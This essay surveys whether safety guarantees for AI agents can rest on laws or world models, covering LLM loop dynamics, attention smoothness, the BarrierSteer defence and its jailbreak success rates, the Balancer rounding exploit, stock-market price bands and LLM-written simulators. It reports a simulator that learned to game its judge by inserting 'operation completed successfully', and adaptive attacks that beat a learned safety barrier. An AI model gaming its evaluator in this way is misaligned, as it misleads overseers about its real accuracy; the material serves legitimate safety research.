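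Song and colleagues measured how often this happens. To get a potential they could compute for any formula, including ones outside the sample, they had a program search for an explicit expression. The best one has 49 parameters and depends on features such as a formula's complexity and syntax. Among the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, this potential fell in 69.56%, rose in 25.83% and stayed level in the rest. If ten steps were drawn independently from these transitions, the chance that none of them raised the potential would be about 5%.

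A better expression might reduce the number of rises but could not eliminate them. The second law of thermodynamics is also statistical, but engineers can treat it as certain because a visible exception would require something like 10²³ molecules to move the right way by chance. An agent's rises are not negligible in this way. The heights of the formula agent's states have a standard deviation of about 4.4, and a rise of that size is only about 80 times less likely than the matching descent. An agent that runs for thousands of steps has many opportunities to make one.

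The height of the potential is also unrelated to harm. It measures which states the agent tends towards, and Song and colleagues note that formulas with low potential do not necessarily fit the data better. ATTITUDE has the lowest potential for Claude only because Claude keeps choosing it. If a model regularly deleted files it should keep, the states without those files would have low potential.

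Irreversible actions cause a further problem. Once an agent has sent an email that the recipient has read, it cannot return to the earlier state. The backward probability is zero, so no finite heights can satisfy the equation. Song and colleagues suggest that detailed balance may fail when an agent's states involve many tool calls and outside systems. Their own agents proposed words, numbers and formulas, which a model can take back.

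The potential may still help people tune an agent. For example, they can generate several candidate answers and accept one only if at least n of them agree. When each answer has a small probability, this multiplies all differences in potential by about n. The agent then follows its existing tendencies more strictly, which makes it more predictable but leaves harmful tendencies in place.

### Loops that settle and loops that wander

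Song and colleagues also ran Claude and Gemini in loops, with each model's answer becoming its own next prompt. They started the chains from 100 words and letter strings, including nonsense such as TTTTT. Within ten steps, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE. A state that draws in runs from many starting points is called an attractor. A safety proof could use an attractor if it were safe and every run provably ended there.

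The usual way to prove this is to show that each step F is a contraction, which means that

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ c|x − y|

for some c below 1 and all x and y. Any two runs then approach each other, whatever their starting points. With c at 0.8, the distance between them shrinks to about a tenth in ten steps.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) studied loops in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own sentence. He ran DeepSeek-R1 8B for 50 steps with each of two prompts, starting from the same sentence about the power of music. One prompt asked for a more fluent version with exactly the same meaning, and the other asked for a summary that negates the main idea. A separate program converted each sentence into a vector and compared the vectors on a scale where 1 indicates the same meaning.

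With the paraphrasing prompt, the average similarity between successive sentences was above 0.85, and similarity to the original settled at about 0.75. With the negating prompt, average similarity between successive sentences was below 0.5, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and the sentences never settled into a cluster. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, rather than the model, determines whether the loop contracts. This makes a law about the model harder to establish, because a user or an attacker can change the prompt.

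The experiment also does not test contraction in the mathematical sense, which would require two runs of the same loop from different starting points. The published results use only one starting sentence. Tacheny claims no formal guarantee and assumes no Lipschitz bound for the model.

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much inserted text it takes to change the outcome when a model repeatedly continues its own text. In 37 experiments, he ran GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, for 30 steps and inserted a passage partway through some of the runs. A program then sorted the final texts into clusters. About 40 tokens (roughly 30 words) of text that fitted the conversation were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. The insertion explains only part of this, because the model chooses its words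 partly at random and two undisturbed twins already ended in different clusters 35% of the time. The largest increase over that baseline was 32 percentage points, with 400 tokens.

Whether the change lasted depended on how much of the text the loop retained. When the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left 36% of runs outside their original cluster at the end, and only about 16% were still in the cluster they had entered just after the insertion. When it kept the full history, the share outside the original cluster passed 50% at about 400 inserted tokens and reached 75% to 80% at 1,500.

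The surrounding software enforces the memory limit, so the limit holds whatever the model does. Once the inserted passage has dropped out, the model can no longer read it, but it can still read what it wrote under the passage's influence. The limit therefore does not guarantee recovery. The clusters reflect only how similar the texts are, so a loop could stay in its cluster while giving dangerous advice.

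### Claims of chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences between two runs grow exponentially. If δ(t) is the difference after time t, then

|δ(t)| ≈ |δ(0)| e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, argue that models which write out their reasoning show signs of this behaviour.

They used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and made it always choose the highest-scoring token, so that random word choice could not make two runs differ. They then changed the vectors that represent the prompt by a total of 0.00025 to 0.0005, which is about the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1 in the 16-bit arithmetic they used. In about 90% of pairs, the changed and unchanged runs first produced identical text, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank during this period. Then one token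 differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

These jumps differ from the smooth exponential growth in the definition, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust value for λ. They also point to recurring patterns and fractal-like geometry in the model's last layers, which are suggestive but less direct evidence. The jumps may have a simpler explanation. A tiny change has no visible effect when one token clearly has the highest score, but it can decide which token the model picks when two scores almost tie. Similarly, a tiny change to a number close to a half can determine whether it rounds up or down.

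Sudden jumps in behaviour are a bigger problem for a safety proof than chaos. A double pendulum is chaotic, but it cannot gain energy by itself, and its equations limit how far two runs can separate over a short time. No such limit applies to how much an agent's behaviour can change when one token changes.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how much earlier text the model could use. With a medium-sized window, the two runs never separated, because identical tokens filled the window and the changed prompt was no longer in it. With larger windows, the runs did separate, but later. This agrees with Kaplanski's finding that inserted text has a less lasting effect when the loop does not retain it.

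### How smooth a transformer is

The jumps come from choosing a token. Each step of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists of continuous operations before that choice. Jaca and colleagues found that halfway through the network, the size of a small disturbance was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. So a Lipschitz bound might be possible for this part of the process.

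The main obstacle is self-attention, which combines information from different tokens by replacing each token's vector with a weighted average over the text. The weights depend on the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs.

A toy case with one number per token shows why. Let three tokens have the values x, R and −R, and let the first token give each value y a weight proportional to e^(xy). At x = 0 the weights are equal, so the weighted average is zero. A slight increase in x moves weight from −R to R, and the average rises at a rate of 1/3 + 2R²/3. That rate is 1 when R is 1 and 67 when R is 10, and it grows without limit as R increases.

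In practice, transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors, which keeps R finite. For vectors within a fixed radius, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. The bound on sensitivity is therefore ten times as high for a text 100 times as long. The worst case does grow this fast over a certain range of lengths, although some long texts, such as one token repeated many times, have a small local constant. Jaca and colleagues measured roughly √n growth in a trained model. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also concludes that bounds exist for limited regions and grow with the length and size of the input.

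Each of these constants applies to one operation, and the constants multiply across successive operations. If each of 30 layers had a constant of 2, the bound for the whole stack would be 2³⁰, or about a billion. A test with a safety margin of 1 would then cover only input changes smaller than about a billionth. The network's actual sensitivity is probably far lower, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone establishes a tighter bound.

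Even a tight bound might be of little use for text. It would guarantee that slightly different vectors lead to slightly different scores, but real prompts differ by whole tokens. Replacing one word probably moves the input much further than such a bound could cover.

### Barrier functions on hidden states

Engineers can also try to impose a law on a model instead of looking for one. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep machines in safe states, to the internal states of a language model. Its method, BarrierSteer, works on the hidden state h, a vector in one of the model's layers that contains information about the request and the response so far.

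Engineers can use mechanics to derive a barrier function for a car following a lorry. Nobody has a formula for harmful text, so Tran and colleagues train a small neural network, b(h), to output positive values for the hidden states of safe responses and negative values for those of unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so every position in an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even those in an innocuous opening phrase.

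While the model writes, the program evaluates b at every token. If b is negative, the program replaces the latest change in the hidden state with the closest change u that satisfies

∇b(h) · u + αb(h) ≥ 0,

where ∇b(h) · u is the rate at which b changes and α sets the strength of the correction. A formula gives u directly, so a correction adds only about 2.4 milliseconds per token on the smallest model they tested.

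Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected change satisfies this condition. Locally, a state in the learned safe set therefore stays there, and a state outside moves back towards it at an exponential rate. The proof assumes that the hidden state changes by exactly u. This kind of assumption suits a car, whose position changes at a rate equal to its velocity, but a transformer computes its next hidden state from the next token and all the earlier text. They use their equation only as a single-step approximation and check again at every token. They do not prove that a whole response stays in the set.

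The specification is a bigger weakness than the world model. The theorem concerns the set of hidden states that the network learned to treat as safe. If this set includes the hidden states of a harmful response, BarrierSteer will let that response through without violating the theorem. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property and is not a worst-case guarantee about text.

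The test of the method used harmful requests kept out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer, according to an automatic classifier.

| Model | Nine known attacks, before | After | Adaptive attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
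| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

The nine known methods used in the test had also generated the training data, unlike the adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model. On Gemma, none of the known attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attack still worked about half the time, with large differences between training runs. The near-zero success rates therefore apply to attacks that resemble the training data, and a real attacker could use other kinds.

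BarrierSteer hardly changed the models' scores on general knowledge, but the share of mathematics problems Qwen2-1.5B solved fell from 25% to 13%. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on the same model reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless test prompts. The defence is useful and anyone can tune it, but the barrier inequality adds little assurance when the boundary comes from a few hundred examples of harmful requests.

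### World models inside capable agents

Nobody has written a world model for most open-ended domains, but a capable agent may already contain one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The paper also gives an algorithm for extracting this model from the agent's policy.

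"Well enough" means that the agent satisfies a regret bound. For every goal in the set, its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance by no more than a fixed proportion. The goals take several steps, because an agent that only has to think one step ahead can do well without a full model. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other, and the agent must be able to observe the state. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture, training or rationality.

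To illustrate the extraction, suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability p, which an outsider wants to know. The outsider gives the agent a choice of two goals for the next 100 presses, either at most r openings or more than r, and the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. As the outsider raises r from 0 to 100, the agent's choice switches at about r = 100p, so the outsider can estimate p from the switch point. The estimate is more accurate if the goals involve more presses or the agent makes fewer mistakes.

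A verifier could use the extracted model as F, but the theorem does not remove the need for validation. It assumes that the agent performs well on every goal in the set in the real environment. Evidence for that would normally come from testing the agent there, and tests miss rare failures. The extracted model is also approximate. In the door example, a probability of one in a million would look the same as zero, although a safety proof may depend on the difference.

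The model also describes only what would happen after each action, not which action the agent will take. An agent that is good at stealing money needs an accurate model of the bank's software just as much as one that is good at protecting it.

The theorem is further limited because it assumes fixed transition probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for a door or a board game, but an agent trading in a market changes its environment when other traders notice its orders and respond.

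## Conserved balances and price limits in financial markets

Nobody has equations for how market participants will behave, but some markets have built-in limits that resemble physical laws. Certain contracts keep a quantity constant through every trade, and stock exchanges refuse trades at prices too far from recent ones. Trading programs already operate under both kinds of limit, so there is a record of what the limits guarantee and how they fail.

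### An exchange that conserves a product

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Some smart contracts are exchanges. Investors deposit two kinds of token, A and B, in a pool, and the contract trades with anyone at a price it computes from the pool's contents. Under the constant-product rule, a pool with x units of A and y units of B must have the same product xy after a trade as before it, if there is no fee. A trader who pays in a units of A therefore receives

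b = y − xy/(x + a) = ya/(x + a)

units of B. If the pool holds 100 A and 100 B, a payment of 10 A buys 1,000/110, or about 9.09 B. The pool then holds 110 A and 90.91 B, and the product is still 10,000.

No trading strategy gets around the constant-product rule. In a pool of 100 A and 100 B with no fee, two payments of 5 A buy 4.76 B and then 4.33 B, the same total as one payment of 10 A. Paying that B back in returns exactly 10 A. Nobody can empty the pool by trading, because taking 99 of the 100 B costs 9,900 A and no finite payment buys all 100. With a 0.3% fee, the contract ignores 0.03 of the 10 A when it calculates how much B to pay out, so the product of the two balances rises from 10,000 to about 10,003. The product therefore never falls in a trade, and anyone with a copy of the ledger can check this. Deposits raise the product and withdrawals lower it, so they need a separate rule.

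Keeping the product constant does not preserve the pool's value, however. Suppose the price of A on other exchanges collapses from 1 B to 0.01 B. Traders will sell A to the pool until its price matches, leaving it with 1,000 A and 10 B. The product is still 10,000, but the value of the pool's contents has fallen from 200 B to 20 B. The original 100 A and 100 B would be worth 101 B if investors had kept them outside the pool.

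Other contracts that rely on the pool's price can also fail. Someone who pays 900 B into the original pool takes out 90 A and raises the price of A from 1 B to 100 B. A lending contract that used this price would value A as collateral at 100 times its earlier price. Both programs would be working as written, and the fault would lie in designing the lending contract as if the pool's price reflected what A is worth elsewhere.

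### The Balancer loss

The algebra above uses exact numbers, but a contract computes in whole multiples of a tiny unit, so it has to round. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer, an exchange protocol, and took more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at over $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code, and mentions reports that about $45 million was recovered.

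The affected pools used a more complicated formula than the constant product, but a trade was still supposed to preserve an invariant. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains the error. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the contract converted that amount to a common scale and rounded it down, so it charged for slightly less than it paid out. A comment in the code shows that the programmers knew about the rounding and expected its effect to be minimal.

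That was reasonable for a pool with normal balances, where an error of one unit in a million hardly matters. But traders could temporarily shrink these pools until one unit was a significant part of what remained. The attackers did this and used the rounding to lower the invariant, which reduced the price of the pool's own shares. They could then repay the shares they owed for less than they had taken out.

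Certora had verified parts of these pools in 2022. It had proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Both are conservation laws, and neither prevents this theft, because they put no limit on what a trader can gain from a series of swaps. Certora now names two properties that would have exposed the error:

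- Swapping one token for another and back never leaves the trader with more than at the start.
- No operation lowers the value of a single share in the pool.

The code was wrong, and the specification was too weak for the verifier to detect the error. The model also contributed, because Certora had replaced some of the pool's arithmetic with a simplified version, which it says can hide small rounding errors that accumulate. The attackers distorted the pool's own valuation of its shares, and an incorrect outside price was not the cause.

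Reviews by other firms did not prevent the loss either. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) report that their company, OpenZeppelin, had audited earlier versions of the code, before developers introduced the weakness. An audit, like a proof of program correctness, applies only to the version the auditors examined.

For the next version of Balancer, Certora proved the back-and-forth property only for a simplified pool, because the full calculation was too complex for its prover, and added tests for the rest. Certora sells verification and so has an interest in presenting this as strong assurance, but it acknowledges that the property does not rule out every exploit. Trail of Bits also warns that the usual rule of rounding in the protocol's favour is no longer enough to catch unusual cases.

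### Price bands for shares

Stock exchanges limit how quickly a price can change. The current US rule is a response to the crash of 6 May 2010. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), written by two economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes that crash. In 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the prices moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

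Their first remedy was to pause a share for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. But the trigger was a completed trade, so a single mistaken trade could halt a share. From 2013, the exchanges replaced this with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks the trade itself. It works in four steps:

1. A computer averages the share's trade prices over the past five minutes to get a reference price.
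2. It sets a band around the reference price, 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. In an example from the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.
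4. If traders do not fill or cancel the orders at the limit in that time, trading stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

The band resembles a limit on a car's speed, since it restricts how far the price can move in a short time whatever the trading programs do. The limit is loose because the reference price follows the market and can change every 30 seconds if the average has moved by at least 1%. If every change lowered the reference by the full 5%, a share could fall about 43% in five minutes without a pause. Averaging makes the real limit much tighter, but the auction after a pause sets a new reference price, so the rule does not guarantee a minimum price for the day.

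The Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025. Pauses rose 22.5% from 2024. About one limit state in nine led to a pause, which suggests the 15-second delay avoids many unnecessary interruptions.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

The rule had its first severe test on a Monday when share prices fell sharply around the world. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of the SEC staff's investigation. The most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. Five minutes later it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

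Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products, the SEC's chief economist said in remarks reported in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24 but little consensus*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets and have shares that trade on an exchange. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, so halts in hundreds of ETFs were a sign that prices had moved away from those values.

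Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs had at least one pause that day. To find what distinguished these funds, they ranked a sample of 926 funds by each factor and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were 7 times as likely to pause, and those that lost the most standing orders were 5 times as likely. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely, perhaps because investors who wanted to leave the stock market quickly sold those funds first.

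In the opening minutes, people were offering to buy or sell less than a tenth of the usual quantity of exchange-traded products near the current price. The price bands could block trades at extreme prices but could not make anyone willing to buy. Of the 231 funds in the sample that paused, 180 first paused in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were twice their usual width.

The exchanges had a second safeguard, which stops all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. It was not triggered, even though the fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8%. The official index fell by only 5.2%, probably because its calculation used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. At 9:35, only 38% of the index's companies listed on that exchange had started trading. The safeguard worked as specified but relied on an out-of-date measurement.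 The proofs about aircraft avoid this problem by assuming that the sensors are exact.

### Whether halts calm a market

Some of the rules seem to have made that morning worse. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that SEC staff found NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many ETFs, used its own narrow price bands. The bands restricted how fast the funds could recover after a halt and may have caused further delays. InvestmentNews describes an industry survey in which ETF providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the rules on halts should change, but not on how.

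The longer record is mixed. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to the earlier band after a pause, so at least some pauses interrupted a temporary shortage of orders rather than a lasting change in value. Limit Up-Limit Down led to fewer pauses than the first remedy in large companies and more in smaller ones. It did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, which Moise and Flaherty used as a proxy for obvious errors.

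The exchanges are more positive, saying in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that data from the trial period and later studies show the rule has dampened volatility. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2019. The exchanges designed it, so they are not neutral. A more basic problem is that halts happen when prices are already unstable, and nobody can observe what the same share would have done without a halt.

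There is also a theoretical reason to expect harm. In a 1994 paper on circuit breakers, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that traders who fear being locked out by a halt will trade earlier, which pushes the price towards the limit and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) looked for it on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had daily price limits, and found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit. Evidence for the same effect at the lower limit was weak.

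China may have provided a more dramatic example of the magnet effect in January 2016. A rule that took effect on 4 January stopped trading for 15 minutes if a main share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell by 7% that day and again on 7 January, both times within minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt. The regulator then suspended the rule. Investors were also worried about China's currency and economy, so the falls do not prove a magnet effect, but the rush to sell after each restart is what the theory predicts.

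The magnet effect would be a serious problem for a safety proof because the price limit itself may change W, the set of disturbances that the proof has to cover. Data from before the limit existed may therefore not describe W afterwards. Engineers do not face this problem with wind, since calculating how much wind an aircraft can tolerate does not make the wind stronger.

### People who respond to the model

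The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time fitted equations to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the numbers in those equations depend on decisions people made under the old policies. When the policy changes, people have reason to decide differently, and the numbers change too.

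The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears. Lucas proposed basing models on things that a policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. These would be structural priors if economists could measure them reliably, but economists disagree about how far such models have succeeded.

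Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied a similar problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where publishing a prediction changes what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster publishes a monthly forecast of the percentage of depositors who will withdraw their money from a bank. Two per cent would withdraw anyway, and a forecast of θ per cent frightens another εθ per cent into withdrawing, so actual withdrawals are 2 + εθ per cent. The forecaster then uses each month's result as the next forecast.

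| Month's forecast | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.75% | settles at 4% |
| ε = 1.5 | 2% | 5% | 9.5% | 16.25% | a bank run |

At 4%, the forecast is correct given how people respond to it. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single such point if

ε < γ/β.

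Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the training error curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of that error can change when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the condition makes the process a contraction. In the bank example, the training error is half the squared error, so γ and β are both 1 and the forecasts are certain to settle if ε is below 1.

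The theorem is exact, but it depends on ε, a Lipschitz bound on human behaviour. An engineer can calculate γ and β from the program, while ε has to be estimated by observing people. Depositors who barely react to forecasts in a quiet year may react strongly after another bank fails. A stable point can also be harmful. When ε is 0.5, the published forecasts are accurate, but twice as many people withdraw their money as would have without the forecasts.

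### Whether there are social laws

Philosophers disagree about whether social science can have laws. In 2004, Harold Kincaid and John Roberts published opposing essays, *There Are Laws in the Social Sciences* and *There Are No Laws of the Social Sciences*.

Kincaid argues that a law identifies a causal influence and need not predict the final outcome. The law of gravity gives the gravitational force on a falling leaf, but wind and air resistance also affect where the leaf lands. Similarly, a rise in price tends to reduce demand, even if a change in fashion sometimes hides the effect. If such exceptions disqualified economic laws, they would disqualify many accepted laws of physics too.

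Roberts replies that the law of gravity gives the gravitational force exactly, with no exceptions, and that physics has rules for adding the other forces. But the economic generalisation holds only "other things being equal", and nobody can fully list those other things. Without such a list, he argues, the generalisation is not definite enough to count as a law. He does not consider this a failure of social science, which can still discover useful regularities in particular societies and periods.

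Kincaid may be right about what it takes to explain an event, but a safety proof needs more. It must limit the combined effect of all influences in W, and a tendency that other influences can override does not provide such a limit. Roberts's distinction therefore matters here, although Kincaid's argument is a useful reminder that a physical model also depends on how complete its list of forces is.

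### Limits that depend on enforcement

A computer enforces a price band or a constant-product rule by rejecting any trade that would break it, just as a bank can enforce a spending cap on an agent. As long as the computer does this correctly, the limit holds for every trader and trading program, including ones nobody has tested, without relying on a law of human behaviour. The limit cannot be used to predict how much traders will want to sell, or what they will do when they cannot sell.

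People choose where and when such a limit applies. The US price bands cover only regular trading hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Exchanges plan to start trading overnight on 6 December 2026, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows temporary bands for those hours. They will be set 20% above and below the closing price and a later evening price, and reaching one will not automatically pause trading.

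For most shares the overnight band must also extend at least $3 each way, so that cheap shares do not get a band of only a few cents. If both reference prices are $5, the share can trade anywhere from $2 to $8. If both are $2, there is effectively no lower limit, because the band would extend below zero.

The exchanges acknowledge that the overnight bands may sometimes keep a price from reflecting new information. They consider this acceptable because the bands protect investors when few people are trading. The bands end at 4:00 a.m., before many companies publish their results. Anyone the bands kept from selling at a lower price overnight can then try again.

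## World models that language models write for software and social situations

A price band works without predicting what traders will do, because a computer rejects every trade outside it. Most harms have no comparable automatic check. Proving that an assistant's emails will not drive away a company's customers would require a world model that includes the customers. Nobody can derive such a model from equations, so researchers have started using language models to write world models.

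Language models provide world models for software and social situations in two ways. In the first, the language model acts as a simulator, predicting what the agent will see next from the history of the interaction and the agent's latest action. In the second, it turns a written description of a situation into a formal model that explicitly lists the participants, states, actions and probabilities.

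The choice matters for a proof because a program can search every state of a small formal model but can only sample from a learned simulator. The program also needs access to the state to check it against a specification, and most learned simulators output only images or text. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that describe working systems, mostly video models. Only six offered a way to query objects' states or physical parameters while the simulator runs.

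### Predicting the next screen

A simulator of software has to track changes that the software does not display. When an agent deletes a file, the terminal usually prints nothing, but an attempt to open the file ten steps later should fail.

Alibaba's Qwen team built a test of such predictions for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The test contains 2,170 steps from real sessions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and phones. Another language model compares each prediction with the real output and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The team tried three models as judges, and factual accuracy scored lowest with all three.

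The judge requires an exact match for the result of a calculation, but if a file existed before the session began, its predicted contents only have to be plausible, because the simulator has no access to the real contents. This leniency is reasonable, but a safety proof may depend on whether that file contains a password. The team also found that its model, when trained against the judge, learned to raise its score by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully", and added rule-based checks to counter this.

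*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to simulate four of these environments and several others. It compared a plain prompt with Trace2Env, a system that gives the model rules and examples extracted from past sessions and keeps a record of the current state.

| Environment | Plain prompt | Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Coding tools | 65.9 | 70.6 |
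| Android phone | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Web browser | 54.2 | 59.6 |
| Employee-benefits portal | 88.9 | 98.1 |

These are the judge's marks out of 100, not percentages of correct predictions. The benefits portal probably scores so well because it has only about 20 actions and gives short, regular responses, whereas the open web is much less predictable.

Other measurements also show large errors. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning program will print. Its predictions agreed with the real output 59.4% of the time, or 62.8% when the model also predicted details such as the type of error. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026), phone agents ranked actions using predicted screens. On 14 Korean-language apps absent from training, this worked less well than using the agents' own confidence. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a language model to match predictions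 to states instead of requiring exact text. This avoids penalising harmless differences in wording, but the measured accuracy then depends on the language model doing the matching.

Evidence about social situations is thinner. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict customers' replies in τ²-Bench, a test for customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. The trained model considers several plausible replies before it predicts one. Even perfect accuracy would show only that one language model can predict another.

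### From one step to a hundred

Chu and colleagues distinguish a predictor, which handles one step, from a simulator, which chains many steps together while respecting the rules of its domain. The second task is much harder because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. If every step is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all correct is

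0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a language-model simulator makes an error on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, about 63% of 100-step rollouts contain at least one error. To keep 99% of these rollouts free of errors, the simulator could make only about one error in 10,000 steps. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language-model simulators falls substantially as rollouts get longer.

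A safety proof can allow for errors in the model if they have a known bound. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the model gives each set of possible outcomes a probability within ε of the real one. Then a policy that has a chance δ of causing harm within T steps in the model has a chance of at most δ + Tε in the real world. Over 100 steps, an ε of 0.01 makes this bound useless because it is at least 1, while an ε of one in a million adds at most one in 10,000 to the chance of harm. The errors need not be independent, but ε has to hold in every situation the policy can reach, and average accuracy on a test set does not establish that.

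Real errors are often far from independent. Long and colleagues had an agent play two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (a science laboratory). The agent played each task once in the real game and once in a simulator. The researchers then replayed the actions from the simulated session in the real game.

| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulator | Success on replay |
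|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld session, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with the command "put", which the game does not support. The simulator with the plain prompt reported success and stayed consistent with that false report until the end. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent found the right command, "move". A drop from 97% to 3% suggests that the same few mistakes recurred in almost every task. The agent succeeded most often in the least accurate simulator, so success in simulation is poor evidence that a simulator is accurate.

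Planning makes this worse, because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that this search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner considers 100 harmful plans, and the model has a 1% chance of classing each one as safe. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan is classed as safe is again 63%, and the planner may choose that plan because it looks best.

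### Formal models from a written description

A formal model at least makes its assumptions visible. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write formal models, in this case partially observable stochastic games. Such a game specifies the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the players jointly take actions a in state s, and what each player then observes.

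The researchers wrote 44 scenarios, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. Ten are toy cases for testing the scoring method. Nine are simple games with known rules, for which the researchers also wrote reference models. Eleven describe open-ended situations with scarce resources, safety trade-offs or limits on someone's authority. The last 14 depend on local norms. In one, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed seating, but a member of the venue's staff tells the robot privately that the venue prefers to separate men and women. Some of the 44 scenarios include an action that permanently removes somebody's options.

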